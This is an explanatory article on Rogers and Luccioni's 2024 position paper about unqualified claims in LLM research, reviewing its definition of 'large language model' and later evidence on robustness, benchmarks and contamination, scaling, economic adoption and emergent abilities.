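# "Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes": the 2024 position paper by Rogers and Luccioni

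## What is the paper, and what does it argue?

*Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2024) is a paper by Anna Rogers and Sasha Luccioni about the way researchers describe large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their thesis is that LLM research should be more precise with its key terms and claims. They propose a definition of "large language model", then take up five claims that researchers often repeat and seldom qualify:

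- LLMs are robust: they keep up their performance when inputs differ from the training data or when someone rewords them.
- LLMs are state of the art: they achieve the best performance so far on many tasks, even when they get only a few examples.
- Scale is all you need: performance comes mostly from bigger models, more data and more computing power.
- LLMs are general-purpose technologies, the economists' term for technologies such as electricity that spread across the economy.
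- LLMs have emergent properties, a disputed term with at least four meanings in this literature. In one of them, a property is emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it.

Rogers and Luccioni argue that each claim has many caveats, which people mention much less often than the claim itself. They are "not saying that all these claims are completely false," so their thesis is modest and rather hard to refute. Showing that LLMs are now robust in some respect, for example, would not show that the claim never needed caveats. It is more useful to ask how serious the caveats were in 2024 and how many still apply.

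Rogers and Luccioni argue that researchers who uncritically repeat loose claims about LLMs help to spread narratives shaped by business interests, and may mislead the public and themselves. They also connect the five claims with changes in the field, including a narrowing of research to one approach, costs that most university labs cannot meet, and results that nobody can reproduce. They ran no experiments and rely on other people's studies for evidence. Their impact statement describes the paper as their personal views.

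### How developers build and test LLMs

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights or parameters. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model gets text with something missing, usually the next token, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Nearly all current LLMs use a network design called the Transformer.

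There are two common ways to apply a pretrained model to a task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and hostile ones. Fine-tuning trains the model further on data for that task. Alternatively, a user leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few sorted reviews into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The model's use of those examples is called in-context learning, and testing a model this way is called few-shot evaluation. A fine-tuned model may have learned the task from thousands of reviews, while a prompted model was given three, so "state of the art" can mean quite different things in the two settings.

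Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. A score is misleading if the model's training data included the test items or close variants of them, which is called contamination. Outsiders can rarely rule out contamination for a closed model, whose developer publishes neither the weights nor the training data. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer may still keep the training data private, so contamination can be hard to check there too.

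The claim about scale relies on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error at predicting tokens to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. This error doesn't measure how well a model does at law or arithmetic.

### From preprint to position paper

The paper began as an August 2023 preprint, *Mind your Language (Model)*, which listed Luccioni as first author and discussed four claims. The version for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added a fifth claim, about general-purpose technologies. It lists Rogers first, with a note that both authors contributed equally. Rogers and Luccioni presented it as a poster in Vienna on 24 July 2024.

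Rogers was then at the IT University of Copenhagen and Luccioni at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and datasets. Luccioni's affiliation is relevant because the paper recommends that researchers use open models as baselines. It is no reason to discount the recommendation, but Rogers and Luccioni point out that two preprints describing LLMs as general-purpose technologies had co-authors from OpenAI, and readers should apply the same standard to both affiliations.

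ICML is one of the largest machine learning conferences, and in computer science a conference paper is a final publication. The position paper track was new in 2024. The conference's program chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues, wrote in *ICML 2024* (2023) that many of the field's most important discussions were happening outside traditional technical papers, and that they wanted a place for papers that advocate a viewpoint. The track's chair, Kiri Wagstaff, suggested topics in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (2023), including the strengths and limitations of LLMs, open versus closed models in research, and the concerns of "the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community".

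Reviewers in the main track looked for original research with novel results. Wagstaff set six other criteria for position papers: a clearly stated position, support by reasoning and evidence, significance, potential for constructive discussion, good writing, and attention to the relevant literature. On potential for discussion, she added that the reviewer "need not agree with the stated position". Acceptance therefore shows that reviewers found the case well made and worth discussing, but not necessarily that they thought LLMs were brittle or that emergence was an illusion.

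ICML (2024) counted 75 position papers that year and more than 2,600 papers in the main track, where the acceptance rate was 27.5%. The organisers had expected similar acceptance rates in the two tracks, but the official count doesn't include the number of position papers submitted, so it is unclear whether the rates were similar. The format later spread to NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, which started a track on ICML's model in 2025 and received 657 submissions, according to *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025). ICML's track received 743 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

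Rogers and Luccioni's paper is fairly typical of papers in conference position tracks. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) used an LLM to sort 191 papers from the two conferences and found that 143 (about 75%) mainly urged the field to adjust or improve an existing practice. A human who labelled the papers without seeing the LLM's answers agreed with it in 81% of cases. Only one of the 191 papers stated outright what observation would undermine its position.

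The rules have since become stricter. For 2026, ICML required that a position be falsifiable and that the main text include a section on credible opposing views. It also dropped AI safety from its list of example topics, though the list was explicitly open-ended. Rogers and Luccioni, who wrote under the first year's rules, have no section on opposing views and make several of their concessions to the other side in footnotes.

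### What counts as a large language model

The textbook definition of a language model, which Rogers and Luccioni quote from Jurafsky and Martin, is a model that assigns probabilities to upcoming words or to sequences of words. The two come to the same thing, since the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. Adding "large" raises questions that the textbook does not settle. How many parameters are enough? Does the model have to be a Transformer? What about models that also handle images? Rogers and Luccioni do not expect everyone to adopt one answer. They ask authors to state or cite a working definition, and offer their own, with three criteria:

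1. The model models text and can generate it from an input context, by picking the tokens most likely to fit. The text may take any form, including pixels or audio.
2. The model has had large-scale pretraining, where "large" refers to the amount of data and has nothing to do with the number of parameters. For English they propose a threshold of 1 billion tokens.
3. People use the model for transfer learning, on the assumption that it encodes information that is useful in other tasks. Fine-tuning and prompting are the usual methods.

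Rogers and Luccioni acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. It is inspired by a 2013 benchmark of a billion words, counts only raw source text, and may need adjusting for other languages. It is also low compared with the 780 billion tokens used to train Google's 2022 model PaLM. Counting data has the advantage that a model remains an LLM when engineers shrink it. Rogers and Luccioni give TinyBERT's size as 4.4 million parameters, but it qualifies because it learned from the same text as the full-sized BERT.

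Rogers and Luccioni count BERT, which Google released in 2018, as an LLM, although few people today would think of it as a text generator. Its developers trained it on about 3.3 billion tokens to fill in masked words in a passage, and most users then fine-tuned it to classify text. Rogers and Luccioni admit that generating text with BERT is "tortuous", but argue that it solves the same problem as the GPT models, choosing a token from a vocabulary.

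The older word2vec narrowly misses the definition of an LLM. It turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Its training resembles BERT's and used over 100 billion tokens, a hundred times the threshold, and other systems used its vectors heavily. But a vector cannot generate text on its own, so word2vec fails the first criterion. For the same reason, Rogers and Luccioni regard the vectors that engineers extract from BERT for use in other programs as derived from an LLM, not as LLMs themselves.

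The definition covers GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, because it outputs text. Nobody outside OpenAI can directly check whether it meets the second criterion, since the training data are secret, but no one seriously doubts that it does. Data that mix text with images or sound raise a harder problem. One can count the tokens in a video's transcript, but Rogers and Luccioni concede that there is no unit yet for the information in the pictures.

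The terms "foundation model" and "frontier model" are related to "LLM" but cover different sets of models. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues defined a foundation model as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. This overlaps with Rogers and Luccioni's second and third criteria for an LLM, but it sets no numerical threshold and includes models of images or proteins that don't generate text. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model, for regulatory purposes, as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Whether a model qualifies depends on a judgement about risk, and they acknowledged that the criterion is vague. SciBERT, which was trained mainly on scientific papers, is an LLM by Rogers and Luccioni's definition because researchers use it for a range of tasks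 within science, but hardly anyone would call it a frontier model.

### Where the definition strains

The oddest member of the class is the n-gram model, which is essentially a table of counts. To estimate how likely "mat" is after "on the", a three-word model divides the number of times "on the mat" occurs in its corpus by the number of times "on the" occurs:

P(mat | on the) = count(on the mat) / count(on the)

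Rogers and Luccioni count n-gram models as LLMs if the corpus is large enough, as Google Books is. Such models meet the second criterion because of the size of the corpus, and the first because one can generate (bad) text from the table. Rogers and Luccioni do not explain how an n-gram model meets the third, and it is hard to see that it does. Engineers long used these models inside speech recognisers and translation systems to pick the most fluent of several candidate sentences. Although one could call this transfer, the models were still only estimating how likely a string of words is, which is what they were built to do. Prompting does not work either, because a five-word model that receives a question and three worked examples uses only the last four words.

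If any use as a component in another system counts as transfer, n-gram models meet the third criterion, and it excludes very little. A stricter reading requires the model to apply what it has learned to a different kind of task, as in fine-tuning and prompting. This reading seems better given the examples Rogers and Luccioni chose, but it means that n-gram models don't meet the criterion and that their list contains a mistake.

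The breadth of the definition matters to the paper's argument. Rogers and Luccioni doubt that LLMs are a general-purpose technology partly because LLMs are not a single, generic technology, and they refer back to their definition to support this. A class that ranges from word counts to GPT-4 is certainly not a single technology. But people who call LLMs a general-purpose technology mean Transformers that generate text, and Rogers and Luccioni themselves say that the definition refers to these models in most cases at present.

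Reinforcement learning poses another problem for the definition. In this kind of training, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Yang and colleagues date the rise of the version based on human feedback to 2017–2022. From late 2024, developers relied on reinforcement learning much more heavily, especially for mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and much of the ability of many current models comes from it.

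Those models still meet all three criteria because they generate text, their pretraining is far above the threshold, and people use them for many kinds of tasks. The definition still works for deciding which models belong in the class, but it is much less useful than it used to be for explaining why a model in the class is good at anything. Because "large" counts only raw source text, the answers that a model writes and is scored on during reinforcement learning add nothing to its size. Two models with the same pretraining and very different later training count as equally large, even if one solves problems that the other can't.

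Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to tell what counts as transfer. A model that learned some algebra from predicting web pages transfers that knowledge when it solves an equation, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of equations is doing what its developers trained it to do. Rogers and Luccioni describe LLMs as modeling "text", not language in general, because the models reflect the corpora they learned from. After reinforcement learning, the output also reflects whatever the scorer rewarded.

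Rogers and Luccioni leave room to revise their definition. They list data augmentation and explicit instruction through annotated data among the factors that might one day qualify the word "large", and reinforcement learning could easily be added. A working definition for 2026 would at least have to state what training followed pretraining. Without that, it is hard even to ask whether an ability is emergent in the sense that nobody trained the model for it.

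## Are LLMs robust, state of the art, driven by scale and general-purpose?

Of these four claims, the claim that LLMs are state of the art still needs its caveats most in late 2026, and the claim that they are general-purpose technologies has changed most since 2024. Only some of Rogers and Luccioni's arguments about robustness and scale have held up.

### Robustness

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum described the AI programs of their day as competent within their hand-written knowledge but prone to complete failure just outside it. Rogers and Luccioni accept that unfamiliar input no longer makes LLMs fail completely, but they argue that LLMs are brittle in a subtler way, because a model can get the right answers by relying on patterns that hold in its training data but not elsewhere.

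Researchers call this shortcut learning, and they studied it closely in models of BERT's generation. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, when two sentences had the same words, the first usually implied the second, so the models tended to accept that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". The models had scored well on ordinary test sets because these had the same pattern.

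For later models, Rogers and Luccioni rely on counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with changed rules. Wu and colleagues (2023), for example, asked GPT-4 to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. Its accuracy fell substantially but did not collapse. Rogers and Luccioni take such failures to suggest that the model learned a narrow heuristic rather than the general principle. This is a reasonable reading but not the only one, since most people who understand carrying would also make more mistakes in base 9.

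Few-shot evaluation brought the further problem of prompt sensitivity. Rogers and Luccioni's best evidence for this is an evaluation of 30 LLMs by Liang and colleagues (2022), which found that every model was sensitive to the format of the prompt and to the choice and number of examples in it. Lu and colleagues (2021) found that reordering the same few examples could move a model from near state-of-the-art accuracy to chance. Benchmark scores therefore partly reflect how well the testers wrote the prompt.

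Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, showed several of these problems in one small test. A Caesar cipher shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule is equally simple for every shift, but examples on the web mostly use a shift of 3. In December 2024 they gave GPT-4o 25 English texts to encode and decode. It got 82% exactly right at a shift of 3, 40% at 6 and 34% at 9. When the prompt told it to output only the answer, accuracy at a shift of 9 was 4%.

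Musawi and Lu also tested nonsense words, and decoding accuracy at a shift of 3 dropped from 82% to 16%. Memorisation may not explain all of that drop, since anyone who has decoded most of an English word can guess the rest. Such guessing doesn't help with encoding, yet accuracy there fell from 64% to 4%, which does look like reliance on memorised words. GPT-4o also couldn't reliably apply a rule it had stated correctly. When the prompt asked for a table of letter substitutions first, it wrote accurate tables but still got only 2% of English texts right at a shift of 9.

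GPT-4o is now an old model, and these tests gave it no tools. A current model that can run code needs only a few lines to solve a Caesar cipher at any shift, so the scores are weak evidence of what LLMs can do in 2026. More recent evidence is less direct. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code, with no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of setup. If so, models have improved faster in conditions that resemble their training, which is roughly what Rogers and Luccioni would expect. But this is one benchmark and a tentative explanation, and scores on it kept rising at their earlier pace.

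Rogers and Luccioni also argue that if "robust" doesn't mean perfect, engineers use it to mean something like "sufficiently useful in practice". Whether a model meets that standard depends on whether its inputs will resemble its training data. In many applications they won't, because topics, facts and ways of writing change, and the people furthest from the typical case may be harmed by the errors. They cite asylum seekers whose claims failed because of machine translation mistakes. Since 2024, developers have trained models on many more kinds of situations, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar. This does not show that a model handles unfamiliar inputs well, but for many users it may not matter much whether it does or just encounters fewer of them.

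### State of the art

Rogers and Luccioni broadly agree that pretrained Transformers are the best available systems for most language tasks when they are fine-tuned, or trained further on data for the task. They object to papers that report only few-shot results, because this gives the impression that no other kind of evaluation matters. Their main example is SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, on which few-shot GPT-3 averaged 71.8 and a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model based on BERT, averaged 84.6.

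The comparison is uneven because RoBERTa was trained on each task's own training set, while GPT-3 was given at most 32 examples per task in its prompt. GPT-3 was also about 500 times larger. The 12.8-point gap therefore shows how much task-specific training can help a small model, but not which design is better. RoBERTa is an LLM by Rogers and Luccioni's definition, so the result counts against only the "few-shot" part of the claim. Even the few-shot score may be too high, because testers often use extra labelled data to choose a prompt, and Perez and colleagues (2021) found that performance is worse without it.

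Rogers (2025) used the same two scores in a lecture in September 2025, when GPT-3 was five years old and the scores were more useful as an illustration than as evidence about current models. The distinction between few-shot and fine-tuned models has also blurred, because developers now fine-tune general models on instructions for a wide range of tasks before release. "Few-shot" refers only to the examples in the user's prompt, and even a model given no examples may have trained on thousands of similar questions. The older comparison still matters to anyone with plenty of labelled data and a narrow task, such as picking out company names in contracts, because a small fine-tuned model may be cheaper and good enough.

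GPT-4's bar exam result shows that a comparison with human test takers can mislead even when the score is roughly right. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated US bar exam. Katz and colleagues (2023) put the score at about 297 out of 400, comfortably above the pass mark. Martínez (2023) questioned the percentile because it appeared to come from February sittings in Illinois, where many candidates are retaking an exam they failed in July and score well below the general population of test takers. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 would have been below the 69th percentile in a July sitting, at about the 62nd among first-time candidates, and at about the 48th among those who passed. Martínez also criticised how Katz and colleagues had graded the essays.

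Rogers and Luccioni also cite possible contamination as a reason to doubt the result, though outsiders could not check for it. The objection to the comparison group is much stronger because anyone can look up who takes the exam in February. GPT-4 very probably passed, but its "top 10%" ranking was based on the wrong group of test takers.

For contamination in general, Rogers and Luccioni had better evidence. A collaborative index listed 375 entries on benchmarks and models, and one study found that GPT models scored higher on older benchmarks than on new ones. Neither tells us how many points contamination is worth. Aaditya Singh and colleagues, in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), which Rogers added to the 2025 lecture, estimated this as follows:

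estimated performance gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on its uncontaminated items

A model that scores 80 overall and 74 on the clean items has an estimated gain of 6 points from contamination. The estimate could mislead if the clean items are harder, and it requires access to the training data. Across 13 benchmarks and seven models, Singh and colleagues found that the effect may be much larger than developers had reported. Contamination can't explain every result. When a model proves a previously unproved conjecture, as happened several times in 2026, the proof was not in its training data.

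A leaderboard can mislead even without contamination. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. A few companies could test several private variants of a model there and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the variants' true level, so a company could raise its reported score without improving its model.

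The position paper *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, from ICML 2026, extends the criticism to the way researchers average results. It covers ten benchmarks from public leaderboards in several areas of AI. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leader lacked at least one property that readers would assume, such as a meaningful margin, consistency across tasks, or a lead that survives the removal of one dataset. Often a few outlying datasets produced the whole advantage. The paper proposes wording claims to match the evidence, which would take little effort and is very close to what Rogers and Luccioni asked for.

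A top score also does not necessarily mean that the work is good. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI agents can fix real faults in software, and an agent succeeds if its change passes automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes by recent agents. The benchmark score is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of problems solved to a professional standard. The result does not mean that half of the agents' work is useless, since METR notes that they might do better with human feedback or more careful prompting.

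### Scale

The claim that scale is all you need has a respectable origin in scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that an LLM's prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as scale increases. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula of this form:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, including E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. D counts tokens regardless of what they contain. Replacing poor text with good text changes the constants, but the formula does not predict by how much.

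Rogers and Luccioni argue that the growth of real models cannot show which factor improved performance, because model size, training data, architecture and training methods all changed together. From BERT in 2018 to PaLM in 2022, parameters rose from 340 million to 540 billion and training data from 3.3 billion to 780 billion tokens. Accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, rose from 70.1% to 95.7%, though some contamination is possible. The paper says parameters grew 1,500 times and data 260 times, but its own figures give about 1,590 and 236. It also attributes BERT-large's 340 million parameters to BERT-base, which has 110 million. These errors don't affect the argument, since both parameters and data still grew enormously.

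Rogers and Luccioni suspect that data quality deserves more of the credit. In its PaLM 2 report, Google attributed better English results to better data, and Microsoft presented its small Phi model as a success of high-quality training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested a version of this idea. They took a public training dataset and a published model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of about 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

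This supports Rogers and Luccioni on data, but the models were tiny by current standards. Patel and Han think large models may be less sensitive to data quality because they have spare capacity. They also point out that better recipes probably mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in small models. The experiment also compared data only with recipes, and didn't compare either with scale.

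Rogers and Luccioni's reply to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" has held up less well. Sutton argued in 2019 that methods that use more computation, through search and learning, beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Rogers and Luccioni answered that a program can generate new knowledge of chess or Go by playing, while an LLM depends on text that people have written, so computation "can only take us as far as the data goes." They added that developers go against the lesson whenever they collect or write data for a task that a model does badly.

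Reinforcement learning has since changed this for problems with checkable answers, because a model can learn from its own attempts, much as a chess program does. The gains have been large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The process still relies on human knowledge, since people choose the problems and write many of the checks, but learning from trial and error with lots of computation is very close to what Sutton recommended. Rogers and Luccioni were right that bigger pretraining runs were not everything, and the evidence comes partly from the kind of method Sutton favored.

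The strongest recent evidence on pretraining comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and argued that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. This is about the closest thing in 2026 to a defence of "scale is all you need", although a model can improve at prediction without being larger.

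The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had held out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the (geometric) average probability given to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

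Something clearly changed, but the data do not show how much of the change came from scale. Under a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues', steady growth in parameters and data produces ever smaller falls in loss. If the falls sped up, either the inputs grew faster or the constants improved, and we can't tell which from a plot of loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation, which would be a much better test.

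A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), offers a plausible account in *gw's Shortform* in which both scale and method matter. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to much larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements in method help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Where that is so, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between scale and method. This dependence on scale is another reason not to apply Patel and Han's ratio to the largest models.

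There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, that the plot may not correct for this, and that the held-out dataset is small. Newer models may also do better because they train on more code and the test is made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), found that testing on web text or other material instead changed the results little for 19 open-weight models. This is somewhat reassuring, though none of those models is in OpenAI's plot.

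Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's figures that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training. Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models is less extreme. At equal loss, newer models improved by 6.9 points a year on a general capability index, about half the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. On these figures, pretraining matters a great deal but is not all you need. It is harder to say whether *computation* is all you need, since reinforcement learning also uses a lot of it.

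### General-purpose technology

Rogers and Luccioni judged LLMs by four criteria for general-purpose technologies from the economists Lipsey and Carlaw. Twenty-four technologies in history meet these criteria, including the wheel, the printing press and electricity. Rogers and Luccioni's conclusions look rather different now.

| Criterion | Verdict in 2024 | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single, recognisable generic technology | Not met | Disputed, depends on the definition |
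| Comes into wide use across the economy | Not met | Largely met |
| Has many different uses | Not met; mostly an auxiliary tool | Met |
| Creates many spillover effects | Too early to tell | Clear in software, unclear for the economy as a whole |

The first verdict depended on Rogers and Luccioni's broad definition of an LLM. Even without that problem, the criterion can't require much uniformity, because electricity is on the list despite covering motors, lamps and telegraphs.

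Rogers and Luccioni's argument about how widely LLMs are used was weak even in 2024. The sources they cited for low adoption date from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so they could not show how many people were using LLMs in 2024. They also objected that LLMs depend on specialised chips and labour that only a handful of organisations have. This is a fair point about building the models, but using one requires only an internet connection, just as a factory can use electricity without owning a power station. They attributed ChatGPT's popularity mainly to its simple interface, which may be true, but the criteria concern whether people use a technology, whatever their reasons.

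Adoption has since been fast. Surveys by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 55% of working-age US adults used generative AI in August 2025, up from about 45% a year earlier. Most of this use involves LLM-based chatbots, at home as well as at work. The figure doesn't measure how intensively people use them, and it comes from a rich country. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that few parts of the economy have adopted LLMs.

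Productivity is the weakest part of the case. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, and the records ruled out effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. The data end in 2024, before agents could do long tasks on their own.

Software companies now report much bigger effects. Anthropic said in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argued from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of individual researchers there. But eight times as much code evidently doesn't mean eight times as much progress, and an AI company is about the most favourable case one could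 choose. Modest early figures are also weak evidence against LLMs, since electricity took decades to raise factory productivity because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Rogers and Luccioni's advice to wait for evidence on spillovers was sound in 2024 and is still sound outside software.

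## Do LLMs have emergent properties?

Whether LLMs have emergent properties depends on what the term means. There is fairly good evidence that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, but nobody has yet shown that a model has an ability for which its training data contained no relevant evidence. The confusion between these claims has spread beyond research. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, journalists and even members of Congress have discussed emergent capabilities, often without being clear about what the term implies.

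### Four meanings

Rogers and Luccioni found that LLM researchers call a property emergent when at least one of these is true:

- Nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Bommasani and colleagues used the term this way in 2021 for GPT-3's few-shot performance.
- The model learned it from the pretraining data.
- Smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This is the definition of Wei and colleagues (2022), who listed 137 such abilities.
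- Smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and the change is sharp and unpredictable.

Rogers and Luccioni spend little time on the definition of emergent properties as "learned from the pretraining data". This is nearly the opposite of "not trained for" and describes any successful training, so such properties could simply be called learned.

Rogers and Luccioni have two objections to Wei and colleagues' definition. The first is that small models can sometimes do the tasks that supposedly need a large one, if researchers reword the inputs and give other help. They concede that this is a lot of help, but reply that large models also benefit when testers use extra data to choose a prompt. The second, more serious objection is contamination. If a large and a small model both trained on text similar to the test, the large one should do better because it has more capacity to learn that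 text, in which case the property is just a learned one.

Later work supports a version of this. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out that developers increasingly use their knowledge of common tests when they train models. This is legitimate, but some models get much more relevant training than others. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it, most of the apparent emergence disappeared. Size may still matter, but unequal training evidently produced much of the effect.

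### Sharp jumps and the choice of metric

The best-known argument against sharp jumps, from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), is that a strict metric can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a ten-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

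| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the exact-match score on a ten-token answer from 35% to 90%, though the model makes only 0.9 fewer errors per answer on average. The same calculation connects the argument with scaling laws. Since the loss on a token is −log p, the chance of getting L tokens right is exp(−L × loss). When L is large, a smooth fall in loss produces a steep rise in exact-match accuracy.

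Small test sets make the effect worse. A model that gets half of its tokens right will answer about one question in a thousand correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it will almost certainly score zero and look incapable of the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. On longer answers, exact-match scores jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With a larger test set, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two strict metrics. That share means little unless we know how often researchers used those metrics overall. Stronger evidence comes from Google's LaMDA models, whose jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same tasks by the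 probability the models gave each option.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but it is good enough to show how much the choice of metric can affect how sharp a jump looks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites three-digit addition as a striking jump. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, the models would have got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. This rise is much gentler, and its last step covers a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between. Rogers and Luccioni regard such gaps as an even bigger problem than the metric, because nobody can tell from so few sizes whether a rise is sharp.

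A year after the 2022 paper, its first author, Wei, answered the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei argued that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is no use. This is true, but it does not show that anything changed suddenly inside the model. Rogers and Luccioni reply that the jump may then be a property of the metric and not specific to LLMs, since Schaeffer and colleagues produced similar jumps in a very simple image model.

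Wei's other replies are stronger. Some jumps remain even under smoother metrics. For example, when models convert English words into phonetic symbols, the loss drops abruptly at a certain model size. And even if a curve would look smooth with enough model sizes, it may be flat up to some point and then rise, in which case extending the flat part would not predict the rise. Wei also knew of no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could be used to forecast exact-match scores.

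Wei contrasted some of GPT-4's results, which OpenAI had predicted from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power, with other abilities that were unpredictable even from models that used half as much. Rogers and Luccioni answer that OpenAI knew in advance which results it wanted to predict and had optimised for predictable scaling, whereas nobody had planned the BIG-Bench tests that way. The comparison is indeed unfair, but they concede quite a lot with this answer, because if prediction works when developers choose the target and plan for it, abilities that nobody thought to test may still come as a surprise.

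### What later studies found

The current version of Berti and colleagues' survey covers work up to 2026, including several studies in which performance still jumped under smoother metrics. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and scored them on the probability they gave to the right option in multiple-choice tests. Performance still jumped once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the loss, so a strict metric cannot explain it.

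Sun and Wang (2025) reached a different result with thousands of models from a public leaderboard. None of their 12 benchmarks showed a sharp jump. However, they pooled models with different designs and training, which could blur jumps that occur at different sizes in different model families.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible way to reconcile these findings. They trained small Transformers on tasks such as counting, using 200 to 250 random seeds at each size. Near the critical size, the runs tended to fall into two groups, failures and successes, but the probability of success rose smoothly with size. A developer who can afford only one run at the largest size could therefore see a jump where the average over many runs would show a gradual rise.

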